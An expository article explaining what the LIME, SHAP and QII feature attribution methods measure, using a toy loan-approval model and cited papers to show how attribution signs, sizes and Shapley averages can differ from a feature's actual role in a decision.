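# Feature attribution explanations (LIME, SHAP and QII): what they report and what they leave out about a feature's role in a decision

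## Feature attributions, Shapley values and the questions people ask about a decision

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine-learning model. Given one prediction, they return one number per input, measuring how much that input contributed to the output. LIME, QII and SHAP, published in 2016 and 2017, are three such methods. All three can work just by feeding the model inputs and reading its outputs.

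People want feature attributions because some models are too large for anyone to read. A loan officer can follow a five-line scorecard, but nobody can follow a model that adds up the votes of several hundred decision trees. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) gave medicine as an example of a field where explanations matter, because doctors were reluctant to use machine-learning models even though these often performed better.

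The obvious way to read a list of attributions is to look for the biggest number, to find which feature counted most. A loan applicant usually also wants to know whether that feature counted for or against her, and whether a different value would have changed the lender's decision. How much of this she can learn from the list depends on what the numbers measure.

### Scores and decisions

A model here is a function that takes a list of features, the recorded facts about a case, and returns a number called the score. Somebody then uses the score to make a decision, usually by comparing it with a threshold.

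Take a lender who records three yes/no facts about each applicant, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether she has a high income, whether she carries a large debt, and whether she has a clean repayment history. The model is

score = 0.5 + 0.2 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.1 × history

and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.55 or more. One applicant has all three features at 1. She scores 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the lender approves her.

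Attribution methods explain her score by comparing it with a background distribution, a set of reference inputs that represents "applicants in general". In the loan model, the background treats each feature as an independent fair coin, so all eight possible applicants are equally common.

| Income | Debt | History | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | approve |
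| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | approve |

The average score is 0.55, and the lender approves half of the eight.

A large debt lowers any applicant's score by 0.2, and a clean history counts half as much as having no large debt. But as the last column shows, the lender approves exactly those applicants who have at least two of three advantages: a high income, no large debt and a clean history. The three are interchangeable for the decision, even though a clean history counts for less in the score. An explanation of the score therefore does not necessarily explain the decision.

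### What an attribution is

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that draws on 105 works, describe an attribution as a vector in which each entry is one feature's signed contribution. They regard completeness as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. Completeness means that the entries add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. For the loan applicant, with the background average as the reference, the three numbers have to sum to 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.05.

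That 0.05 is her distance from the average, and it has nothing to do with the threshold. In the loan model the two happen to coincide at 0.55, but the lender could raise the threshold to 0.65 tomorrow. Every attribution for her score would stay as it was, and the lender would now refuse her. (A method can also take the decision itself as the output, coded 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. The threshold then does affect the numbers.)

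Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with an example from a well-known data set of Titanic passengers. Their model starts from a survival rate of 32% and predicts a 67% chance of survival for one woman travelling third class. Being female accounts for the whole increase. Her third-class ticket lowers the prediction, and being an adult lowers it slightly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko interpret a larger contribution as a larger influence on the prediction, and the sign as showing whether the feature's value pushed the output up or down.

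An explanation like this is local because it concerns one passenger. The same facts could get different numbers in another passenger's explanation. A global attribution gives each feature one number for a whole data set. SAGE, a global method that Sarpong and Commey discuss, measures how much each feature contributes to a model's predictive performance, which is different from how much it moves a prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a model on data in which no feature had any connection with the outcome, and the model still learned patterns from the noise. Their local explanations correctly showed those features moving the predictions. A measure of predictive performance on fresh data should not credit the same features.

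Both local and global attributions are usually presented as a ranking by size. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey for people who use these methods in business, Belle and Papantonis (2020) describe feature attribution as producing a ranking of importance scores, with higher scores for features that mattered more to the model. They add that the scores may not be a complete explanation. Importance here means the size of an attribution, regardless of its sign.

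Across the eight loan applicants, a high income raises the score 0.1 above what it would be on average, and a low income lowers it to 0.1 below. Those two contributions average to zero, which would suggest that income has no effect. A summary of many predictions therefore has to drop the sign and average the sizes of the contributions, which leaves out whether income raised or lowered each score.

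### What people want to know

Belle and Papantonis describe a fictional data scientist, Jane, who builds a loan-approval model. She applies SHAP to one of the model's decisions and shows her colleagues the importance of each feature. They ask whether the model relies so heavily on salary that it misses other factors, how it treats people on low salaries, and at what salary a rejection would become an approval if the rest of this application stayed the same. According to Belle and Papantonis, SHAP cannot answer these questions because they concern how the output would change, while SHAP accounts only for the case at hand. Jane instead plots how the output changes as she varies the salary and holds the rest of the application fixed. Later, the model rejects someone the bank's experts would have accepted, and she uses a counterfactual explanation, which finds a small set of changes that would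 have altered the decision. In their example, the applicant would have got the loan if he had had a permanent contract with his employer.

The questions Jane's colleagues ask are ordinary ones, although Jane is fictional and the questions were written to suit her story. The bank NatWest supported the survey, and its staff advised on the problems that financial institutions face. The questions are easy to confuse with one another, so this section answers them one at a time for the loan model.

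*How much did this feature count?* This is importance, and a ranking answers it directly.

*Did her value help or hurt?* The sign of the attribution shows this. The approved applicant's large debt takes 0.2 off her score, while debt takes 0.1 off the average applicant's. Her debt leaves her 0.1 worse off than average, so its attribution is negative. The answer depends on the background. If everyone in the background had a large debt, hers would make no difference.

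*What happens if the feature rises?* The answer is the direction of effect, which people often confuse with the sign of the attribution. For an applicant without a large debt, debt has a positive sign because not having one puts her above the average, but raising her debt would lower her score. The sign reflects how her present debt compares with other people's, not how her score would change if her debt changed.

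*Would changing it alter the decision?* A feature is pivotal if changing it alone, to a stated alternative value, would alter the decision. The approved applicant has a score of 0.6. Taking away her high income lowers it to 0.4, and taking away her clean history lowers it to 0.5. The lender would refuse her in either case. Removing her debt raises the score to 0.8, so she would still be approved. Her history is therefore pivotal and her debt is not, although debt has twice the weight of history in the score. The alternative value has to be stated because most real features have more than two values, and a small cut in salary may not change a decision that a large cut would.

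*Does a feature change the decision alone, or only with others?* The applicant with the lowest score in the table, 0.3, has a low income, a large debt and a poor history. Improving any one of these leaves her below the approval threshold of 0.55, but improving any two is enough. For example, she is still refused if only her income rises or only her debt is cleared, but approved if both happen. Features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The loan score is a plain sum, so it has no interactions, but the threshold creates them in the decision.

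A feature's role in a decision consists of its sign, its direction of effect, whether it is pivotal, and which other features it acts with. Every question on this list after the first is about that role.

Changing a feature in the model can have different effects from changing it in the world, which matters to anyone who plans to act on an explanation. Setting the income feature to 1 changes only that feature, while getting a better-paid job might also lead the applicant to pay down her debt. Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal analysis for this reason. Most attributions measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and they have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose. People rarely state these assumptions, and the data satisfy them even more rarely.

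Someone who can run the loan model can answer every question about its behaviour from the table of eight applicants. A reader who has only the three attributions is in a harder position.

### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods calculate their numbers using an idea from economics. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked what a player could expect to get out of a cooperative game, in which players form coalitions and each coalition can earn a certain amount. N is the set of n players, and v(S) is the amount coalition S can earn, with v equal to zero for the empty coalition. The problem is to divide v(N), the amount all the players can earn together, among them.

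Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, restated his answer as a procedure. The players join a coalition one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. A player's marginal contribution is the amount the coalition can earn with her minus the amount it could earn just before she joined. Her Shapley value is the average of her marginal contributions over all orders.

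One of his illustrations is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one player has a left glove and the other a right, whoever joins second brings in the whole dollar, so each gets 50 cents on average. If a third player also has a left glove, the owner of the only right glove gets two thirds of the dollar, and the other two get a sixth each.

As a formula, the Shapley value of player i is

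φᵢ(v) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The last bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order: they can arrange themselves in |S|! ways, the players who come after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are n! orders in all.

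The argument for dividing the earnings this way is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a set of four axioms.

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to what they earn together.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, a player's share of the combined game is the sum of her shares in each.

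(Older accounts count three. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Shapley value*, lists efficiency, symmetry and linearity, because Shapley worded the efficiency axiom so that it already covered players who add nothing.)

Sarpong and Commey outline the short proof that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. It starts with a simple game in which a group T earns 1 if all its members are present, and otherwise nobody earns anything. Players outside T add nothing, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1 divided by the size of T. Every game is a weighted sum of simple games like this one, so additivity fixes the shares in every game.

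These are reasonable conditions for dividing earnings fairly, but none of them concerns a threshold or the effect of moving one player from her current position.

### Features as players

To use the Shapley value on a prediction, treat the features as players and the model's output as their earnings. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so we also need a rule, called the value function, for assigning a value when only some features are present. Štrumbelj and Kononenko keep the present features at their values in the case being explained and average the model's output over all possible values of the absent ones, weighted equally. They then subtract the average output with every feature absent, so that the empty coalition has a value of zero. For the loan model, this is the same as drawing the absent features from the fair-coin background.

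In their worked example, the two players are the bits that a model takes as input. The model returns 1 if at least one bit is 1, and the case to explain is the input (1, 1). Three of the four possible inputs give an output of 1, so the average output is 3/4 when both bits are unknown. If either bit is known to be 1, the output must be 1, which is 1/4 above that average. Each bit alone is therefore worth 1/4, and so are the two together.

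A bit's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the bits can be added. Whichever bit is added first contributes 1/4, and the other contributes nothing, so each bit's Shapley value is 1/8. The two values add up to 1/4, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 3/4.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose this example because earlier general methods failed on it. Those methods masked one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. If you mask the first bit, the output is still 1 because the second bit guarantees it, and the reverse is also true, so both bits get zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this an incorrect explanation, which is fair if the aim is to divide up credit. Zero does correctly reflect that neither bit is pivotal, since changing either one alone to 0 leaves the output at 1. The value of 1/8 corrects the division of credit,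 but it doesn't mean that changing the first bit would change the output.

The same paper derives the number a second way, which shows how the Shapley value handles interactions. Each bit has a separate effect of 1/4, making 1/2 in total, but their joint effect is only 1/4, so the interaction between them is −1/4. The Shapley value splits an interaction equally among the features that take part in it, so each bit gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. This result takes the interaction into account, but nobody can recover the interaction from the total. Štrumbelj and Kononenko left identifying the most important individual interactions to later work.

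They made a stronger claim about the contributions, writing that any effect the features have on the output would show up in them. The axioms do not quite support this. A feature with no effect gets zero, but so can a feature that raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others, because these effects can cancel.

Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because n features form 2ⁿ coalitions, over a million for just 20 features. The paper's main practical contribution was a method of estimating the values by sampling. Each repetition picks a random order of the features and a random background input, then builds two artificial cases. In the first, the features that come before feature i in the order have their values from the case being explained, and the others have the background values. The second differs only in giving feature i its real value too.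 The method runs the model on both cases and averages the difference in output over many repetitions. In the worst case, about 65,000 repetitions per feature bring 99% of the estimates to within 0.01 of the true values, however many features there are. In the experiments, around a thousand were often enough for a reasonably small error.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tried this with eight kinds of model on 23 data sets, using an ordinary laptop. Most explanations took less than a minute, but an explanation for one model took more than an hour on a data set with 279 features. The experiments measured approximation error and running time, but did not test whether the explanations were useful to people. The paper's only evidence of usefulness is several worked cases and a remark that cancer doctors found this type of explanation very useful.

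### Where LIME, QII and SHAP come from

*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits the 2010 paper with introducing Shapley values as a measure of local importance. QII (Quantitative Input Influence), introduced in 2016, measures how much an output depends on an input or group of inputs, given a stated way of replacing them. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from the same year, instead fits a simple linear model to the outputs around the case being explained. Also in 2016, Lundberg and Lee extended the approach of Štrumbelj and Kononenko to unify a range of existing methods in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, and in 2017 they presented the result as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They observed that LIME and several methods for neural networks all produce explanations of the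 same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present, and proved that under three conditions those numbers must be Shapley values. SHAP has since become what Belle and Papantonis call an industry standard, which data scientists often use because they do not know the alternatives well. But as Sarpong and Commey point out, the proof takes the value function as given, and two people who make different choices about what an absent feature means can get different Shapley values for the same prediction.

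## How LIME explains a prediction with a local linear model

LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, around a case, and the surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a model too complex to explain everywhere may still be simple enough to explain near a single input. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025.

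### The algorithm

LIME needs a description of the case in yes/no terms that a person can read. Each term records whether a certain word is present in a text, or whether a patch of similar pixels is visible in a photograph. The model itself may work on different inputs. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the case by switching off a random selection of terms, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
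2. Run the model on every copy and record its output. For a classifier this is usually the probability of one class.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which terms are on, with close copies counting for more and only a limited number of terms allowed.
5. Report the coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimisation:

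ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case, f is the model, and G is the family of simple models allowed as surrogates, with g standing for any one of them. L measures how badly g reproduces f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the g with the smallest total. For linear surrogates the loss is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears in two forms: z is the version the model takes as input, and z′ is its description as a list of ones and zeros. The weight πₓ(z) comes from an exponential kernel,

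πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

in which D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, the setting that decides how fast the weight falls as copies get further away.

The penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K terms and infinite if it uses more, so it only limits the number of terms. Searching for the best K terms would take too long, so the algorithm picks them with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

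The approved loan applicant has a high income, a large debt and a clean history. Each term records whether a copy matches her on one of these facts, and D² is the number of facts that differ. With σ = 1, a copy that differs in one fact gets a weight of 0.37, and a copy that differs in all three gets 0.05. With σ = 3, the weights are 0.89 and 0.72. The choice of σ doesn't affect her explanation, because the loan score is a plain sum that the surrogate can match exactly for any σ. Her coefficients are about +0.2 for income, −0.2 for debt and +0.1 for history.

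LIME's coefficients for this applicant add up to 0.1, while her score is only 0.05 above the average. The coefficients do not have to satisfy completeness, which would require them to add up to that difference. The +0.2 for income compares her high income with a low one, rather than with the average applicant's.

### What the kernel width does

The width σ matters when features interact. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's two-bit model, for example, returns 1 if at least one bit is 1. LIME again explains the case (1, 1), fitting its surrogate to all four possible inputs. If they all get the same weight, each bit's coefficient is 0.5, because the output is always 1 when the bit is on and averages 0.5 when it is off. With σ = 1, the input with both bits off counts for less, and the coefficient falls to 0.27. As σ approaches zero, so does the coefficient.

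*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) identifies what LIME computes at both ends of this range with its default kernel. When all copies count equally, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, which average a player's marginal contributions as the Shapley value does but treat every coalition as equally likely. When the kernel is very narrow, LIME reduces to leaving out one feature at a time, the approach that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had rejected because it gives both bits zero. So for the same model and case, LIME can give each bit anything from zero to a half, depending on the σ that the user chooses. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of altered copies among the choices that a study should report, because it determines what "local" means.

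### Bins, and why the coefficient is not a slope

Most data about people come in columns of numbers, such as age or salary. The standard LIME software converts each column into yes/no terms by dividing it into bins. According to its documentation, the default bins are quartiles, so each of the four holds a quarter of the training data. By default, the software also draws 5,000 samples, reports up to ten features, and sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

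*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software draws a sample. For each feature, it picks one of the four bins with equal probability, then picks a value inside that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The term for that feature is 1 if the sample landed in the same bin as the person whose prediction is being explained, and 0 otherwise. The surrogate's only inputs are these ones and zeros, so a coefficient compares being in the person's bin with being anywhere outside it.

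When the kernel is wide, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the coefficient of feature j is

βⱼ = p / (p − 1) × ( average output with j in the person's bin − average output overall )

where p is the number of bins. The fraction in front turns a comparison with everybody into a comparison with everybody outside the bin.

Suppose a model scores people on age alone, and the average scores in the four age bins are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, for an overall average of 0.45. For a person in the third bin, LIME gives age a weight of 4/3 × (0.8 − 0.45), or about +0.47. Moving to either neighboring bin would lower the person's score by 0.4, so it would be wrong to read the weight as meaning that the score goes up with age or that it goes down with age.

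| Age bin | Score | LIME coefficient | Effect of moving up one bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (youngest) | 0.2 | −0.33 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.07 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.47 | −0.4 |
| 4 (oldest) | 0.4 | −0.07 | no higher bin |

People in the second and fourth bins get the same coefficient, −0.07, even though one group would score higher in the next bin up and the other in the next bin down. The coefficient is also tiny, although moving one bin could double the score.

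LIME's weights can be read as slopes only if the user has switched off the default binning. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, however, explain the weights as the change in the outcome when a feature goes up or down by one unit and the others stay fixed. They warn that this is unrealistic when features move together, but with the default bins the weights don't measure that change even if the features are independent.

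Garreau and von Luxburg point out two other consequences of binning. Two people who fall into the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. The samples also lose the correlations in the data, because the software draws each feature separately. The model may have to score a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience, and that score counts towards the explanation of a real applicant.

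The samples are not very local either. They cover the whole range of the training data, and the default kernel is wide. Under Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the weights, a sample that falls outside the person's bin on every feature still gets more than 40% of the weight of a sample in her bin on every feature.

### When the coefficients follow the gradient

The gradient of a model at a point lists the model's slope there for each feature, so it gives the direction of each feature's effect. Ideally, LIME's coefficients would follow the gradient. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested this on the easiest kind of model, a linear one. They also simplified LIME by using normally distributed data and weighting each sample by its distance from the case being explained, rather than by how many of its features fell in a different bin.

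Each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, and features that the model ignores get zero, up to sampling noise. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. LIME found the right two features and gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. One coefficient is nearly three times the size of the other, even though the two slopes are equally steep. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that people should not rely much on the sizes of the coefficients.

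That result used a kernel width of 1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, although the model used it exactly as before. This happens because the centre of the weighted samples, which lies between the average of the data and the person's own value, moves towards that value as the kernel narrows. At one particular width, the centre can land exactly in the middle of her bin. The samples inside the bin then have the same average value of the feature as those outside it, so a linear model gives both groups the same average output and the coefficient is zero.

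*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* repeats the analysis for the default software, where this problem disappears. The default weights depend only on how many features have left their bins, so for a linear model the width doesn't affect the size of the coefficients. But the bins can cause the same trouble. Take a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, its coefficient is 3.3 times the slope for a person just above zero and −3.3 times the slope for a person just below. With five bins, both people fall into the central bin, and the coefficient is about zero however steep the slope is. When Garreau and von Luxburg tested a linear model with ten features, going from four bins to five reduced all the coefficients to about zero.

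For non-linear models, the kernel width can matter even in the default software. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a smooth non-linear model trained on wine data and found that one feature's coefficient changed sign, which they call worrying. They recommend a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory. A wide kernel avoids the erratic behaviour at small widths, but the explanation then describes an average over most of the data.

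Their theorems also show that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each coefficient depends only on its own feature's function. In the age example, adding a function of income to the model would not change the coefficient for age.

### Why repeated runs differ

Each run of LIME draws new samples, so the coefficients differ slightly between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this noise, but according to *Green LIME* (2025), this instability has since become the most frequent criticism of the method.

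How unstable LIME's explanations are depends on the model and the data. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which reports ten runs on each of 100 images, plain LIME averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement between the rankings of the top ten patches. The two variants in the same test scored lower. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) compares several models trained on the same German credit data, and LIME's scores on a stability index ranged from 0.636 for one kind of tree model to 0.791 for another. Agreement in ranking is a fairly lenient test, because a coefficient close to zero can change sign between runs without changing its rank. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses a test of this kind, defining consistency as the average rank correlation between pairs of runs.

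The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) argues that if one prediction gets several explanations, only one can be true. This seems too strong when the explanations differ only because of sampling noise. Repeated runs of LIME all estimate the same quantity, and Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the estimates settle around a fixed value as the number of samples grows. Their proof requires a very large number of samples, which rises with at least the seventh power of the number of features, but in their experiments with 10 and 20 features, 5,000 samples were enough to match the theory closely.

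The obvious way to make LIME's explanations more stable is to draw more samples, which requires more calls to the model. Fixing the random seed, which the software allows, makes a result repeatable but no more accurate. Widening the kernel also makes the coefficients more stable, but *OptiLIME* (2020) shows that the surrogate then fits the model less well. Other proposals change how the samples are generated. DLIME replaces the random perturbations with a method based on clustering, and *Green LIME* uses the statistical design of experiments to choose samples that are worth querying. One can also run LIME many times and report the spread of the results. This takes a lot of computation, but *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that estimates of LIME's stability changed little with the number of runs, although five runs were slightly too few on one data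 set.

All of these remedies make the estimate more stable, but they don't change what it measures. Even a perfectly stable +0.47 for age would not show that the score falls at both lower and higher ages.

### Reading the sign and checking the fit

If the user has switched binning off and the model is nearly linear over the range the samples cover, a LIME coefficient estimates the slope, so its sign gives the direction of the feature's effect. With binning on, the meaning of the sign also depends on where the person's bin lies. In a nearly linear model, a positive coefficient means that the score rises with the feature if the person is in a high bin, and that it falls as the feature increases if the person is in a low bin. The sign for a yes/no feature likewise depends on the person's own value. For a loan applicant without a large debt, the debt term stands for not having one, so a coefficient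 of +0.2 means that not having a large debt raises the score.

The reader has to check whether the model is nearly linear. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the samples and showing the result to the user. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) define this fidelity as how well the surrogate's predictions match the model's on the inputs used to fit it. The software helps by returning both R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and the surrogate's prediction for the case, which the reader can compare with the model's.

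Suppose we explain the loan decision (1 for approve, 0 for refuse) instead of the score, and weight all eight possible applicants equally. The surrogate predicts 0.75 for the approved applicant, whose true output is 1, and its R² is also 0.75. Both figures fall below 1 because a sum of three separate effects does not fully describe the lender's decision.

A surrogate can fit well without showing what would happen if a feature changed. In the age example, again with equal weights, R² is 0.86 and the surrogate predicts exactly 0.8 for the person in the third bin. It passes both checks because it only has to estimate how her bin compares with the rest, and it does that well. To find out what happens if her age changes, someone has to change it and run the model again.

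## How QII measures influence by replacing inputs

Quantitative Input Influence (QII) works by changing a feature, running the model again and recording the difference. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) uses this method to test whether a model uses a feature such as gender or only other features correlated with it.

The user starts by choosing a quantity of interest, a number that summarises some part of the model's behaviour. It could be the decision about one applicant, the share of women the model approves, or the gap between two groups' approval rates. The influence of feature i on the quantity Q is

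ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

where X stands for the real inputs, and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same inputs with a random value Uᵢ in place of feature i. The random value comes from the population's distribution of that feature and doesn't depend on anything else about the person.

### Use and correlation

Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a moving company that uses a model to help decide whom to hire. The model's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, and men in this example can lift more on average. The model approves 20% of the women. An analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random one, and the number of women approved stays the same. Replacing their lifting ability in the same way raises women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences the women's results more than gender does.

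Gender is correlated with hiring here because it is correlated with lifting ability. Replacing an applicant's gender with a random one breaks the correlation with lifting ability. The approval rate can then change only if the model uses the gender field, so a field the model doesn't use has an influence of exactly zero.

Women can still do worse than men when gender has zero influence, but the difference then comes through other inputs, and the company may have to show that it needs strong lifters. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, point out that when correlations are broken, the model may have to classify cases that make no sense, such as pregnant men, and the outputs for these cases count towards the measured influence.

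### When a single replacement gives a sign

For one person's decision, the quantity of interest can be whether the model approves her, coded 1 or 0, or whether she keeps the decision she received. With the second quantity, a feature's influence is the probability that replacing it changes the decision, which Datta and colleagues interpret as the probability that the feature is pivotal. Because a probability is never negative, this number does not show whether the feature favors approval or denial.

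When the quantity is approval, influence can be negative, but the sign of a single feature's influence only reflects whether the applicant was approved. Replacing an approved applicant's feature cannot improve her outcome, so none of her features can have a negative influence. Likewise, none of a refused applicant's features can have a positive one.

The approved loan applicant has a high income, a large debt and a clean history. If a fair coin flip sets her income to high or low instead, the lender refuses her half the time. Her chance of approval falls from 1 to 0.5, so income has an influence of 0.5. History also has an influence of 0.5. Debt has an influence of 0, because the lender approves her with or without it.

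A low income would certainly get her refused. The influence of her income is only 0.5 because half of the random draws give her back the high income she already has. If nine in ten applicants had a high income, the influence of hers would fall to 0.1, even though a low income would still get her refused. Datta and colleagues also allow the user to replace a feature with a fixed value instead of a random one. If that value is a low income, the influence of her income is 1, which shows directly that it is pivotal.

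| Quantity of interest | Can a single feature's influence be negative? | What the sign shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model approves one person | Yes | Only whether the model approved or refused her |
| Whether one person keeps her decision | No | Nothing |
| The same, averaged over everyone | No | Nothing |
| A group's approval rate | Yes | Whether the group's own values raise or lower its rate compared with random values |
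| The gap between two groups' approval rates | Yes | Whether the feature widens or narrows the gap |
| One person's score | Yes | Whether her value raises or lowers her score compared with random values |

Averaged over all eight loan applicants, the probability that a replacement changes the decision is 0.25 for each of the three features, even though a large debt counts against approval and the other two features count in favor of it.

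Measuring influence on the score restores the sign. For the approved applicant, the influence is +0.1 for income, −0.1 for debt and +0.05 for history. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2017) used QII this way to explain predicted film ratings, measuring each feature's influence in stars.

### Features that act only together

Replacing one feature at a time misses features that matter only in combination. Datta and colleagues describe a model that returns 1 only for people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person on a low income, replacing either feature alone never changes the result, so each has zero influence, even though replacing both together sometimes changes it.

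This is common in real models. Datta and colleagues examined 19,537 people whose incomes a model had classified as high or low. For more than half of them, no single feature had any influence.

They therefore define the influence of a set of features S in the same way, by replacing all of them at once with values drawn together from the population. The marginal influence of feature i is the amount it adds to a set that the user has already replaced:

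ι(i, S) = Q(X₋ₛUₛ) − Q(X with both S and i replaced)

This amount depends on which other inputs have already been replaced, so Datta and colleagues use the Shapley value to average it over all orders of replacing the inputs. For the young person on a low income, the influence of replacing both age and income is split between them, as the credit was split between two bits in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example.

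The table gives the influence of every set of features on the loan applicant's approval.

| Features replaced | Chance of approval | Influence of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Debt | 1 | 0 |
| History | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income and debt | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Income and history | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Debt and history | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| All three | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If debt comes first in the order, replacing it has no effect. If income comes before it, her chance of approval has fallen to 1/2, because she might now have a low income. Replacing her debt as well raises the chance to 3/4, since someone with a low income and a clean history gets the loan if she has no large debt. The marginal influence of debt is then −1/4, as it is when debt comes after history or after both. Debt comes after at least one other input in two thirds of the orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3 × (−1/4) = −1/6. Income and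 history get +1/3 each, and the three values add up to 1/2, the influence of replacing everything.

So debt scores 0 when the analyst replaces it alone and −1/6 in the Shapley version. The zero is right about her present position, where clearing the debt would not change the decision. The −1/6 reflects that, with the debt, it takes fewer other problems for the model to decide against her. A reader who saw only one score might think that the model ignores debt (from the zero) or that the debt could have changed the decision by itself (from the −1/6).

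Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method starts from the background and fills in the applicant's real values, while QII starts from her real values and replaces them. Both give the same Shapley values for this decision because they average over all orders.

Datta and colleagues justify the Shapley value with axioms other than the usual ones. They think additivity makes little sense for influence, so they use a result by the economist H. Peyton Young that replaces it with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if a feature adds at least as much influence to every set in one setting as in another, its total influence is also at least as large in the first setting. The resulting values are the same as under the usual axioms, so they still satisfy additivity.

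Datta, Sen and Zick accept that other averages can be reasonable. The Banzhaf index, which gives every set the same weight, would be 5/16 for the applicant's income, −3/16 for her debt and 5/16 for her history. These add up to 7/16 instead of 1/2. The Deegan–Packel index uses only the smallest sets of features that can alter the decision and divides the credit for each set equally among its members.

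### Published versions with different signs

The 2016 definition and the film-rating paper both subtract the result after replacement from the original result, so a positive number means that the person's real value raised the quantity. Sliwinski and colleagues describe QII with the subtraction reversed, so under their formula the loan applicant's income would get −1/3 and her debt +1/6. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses a related measure with no sign, the probability that a program's output changes when the inputs to one part of the program are independently redrawn.

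The original paper also uses signs inconsistently. In its experiments on gaps between groups, it calls a feature's influence negative when replacing the feature would narrow the gap, though by its own definition that influence should be positive. Anyone reading a QII value therefore needs to know the quantity of interest and the order of subtraction.

### The experiments on income and arrests

Datta and colleagues tested QII on two data sets. One came from the US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other came from a long-running survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984, and the models predicted whether a person had ever been arrested. Both applications were hypothetical.

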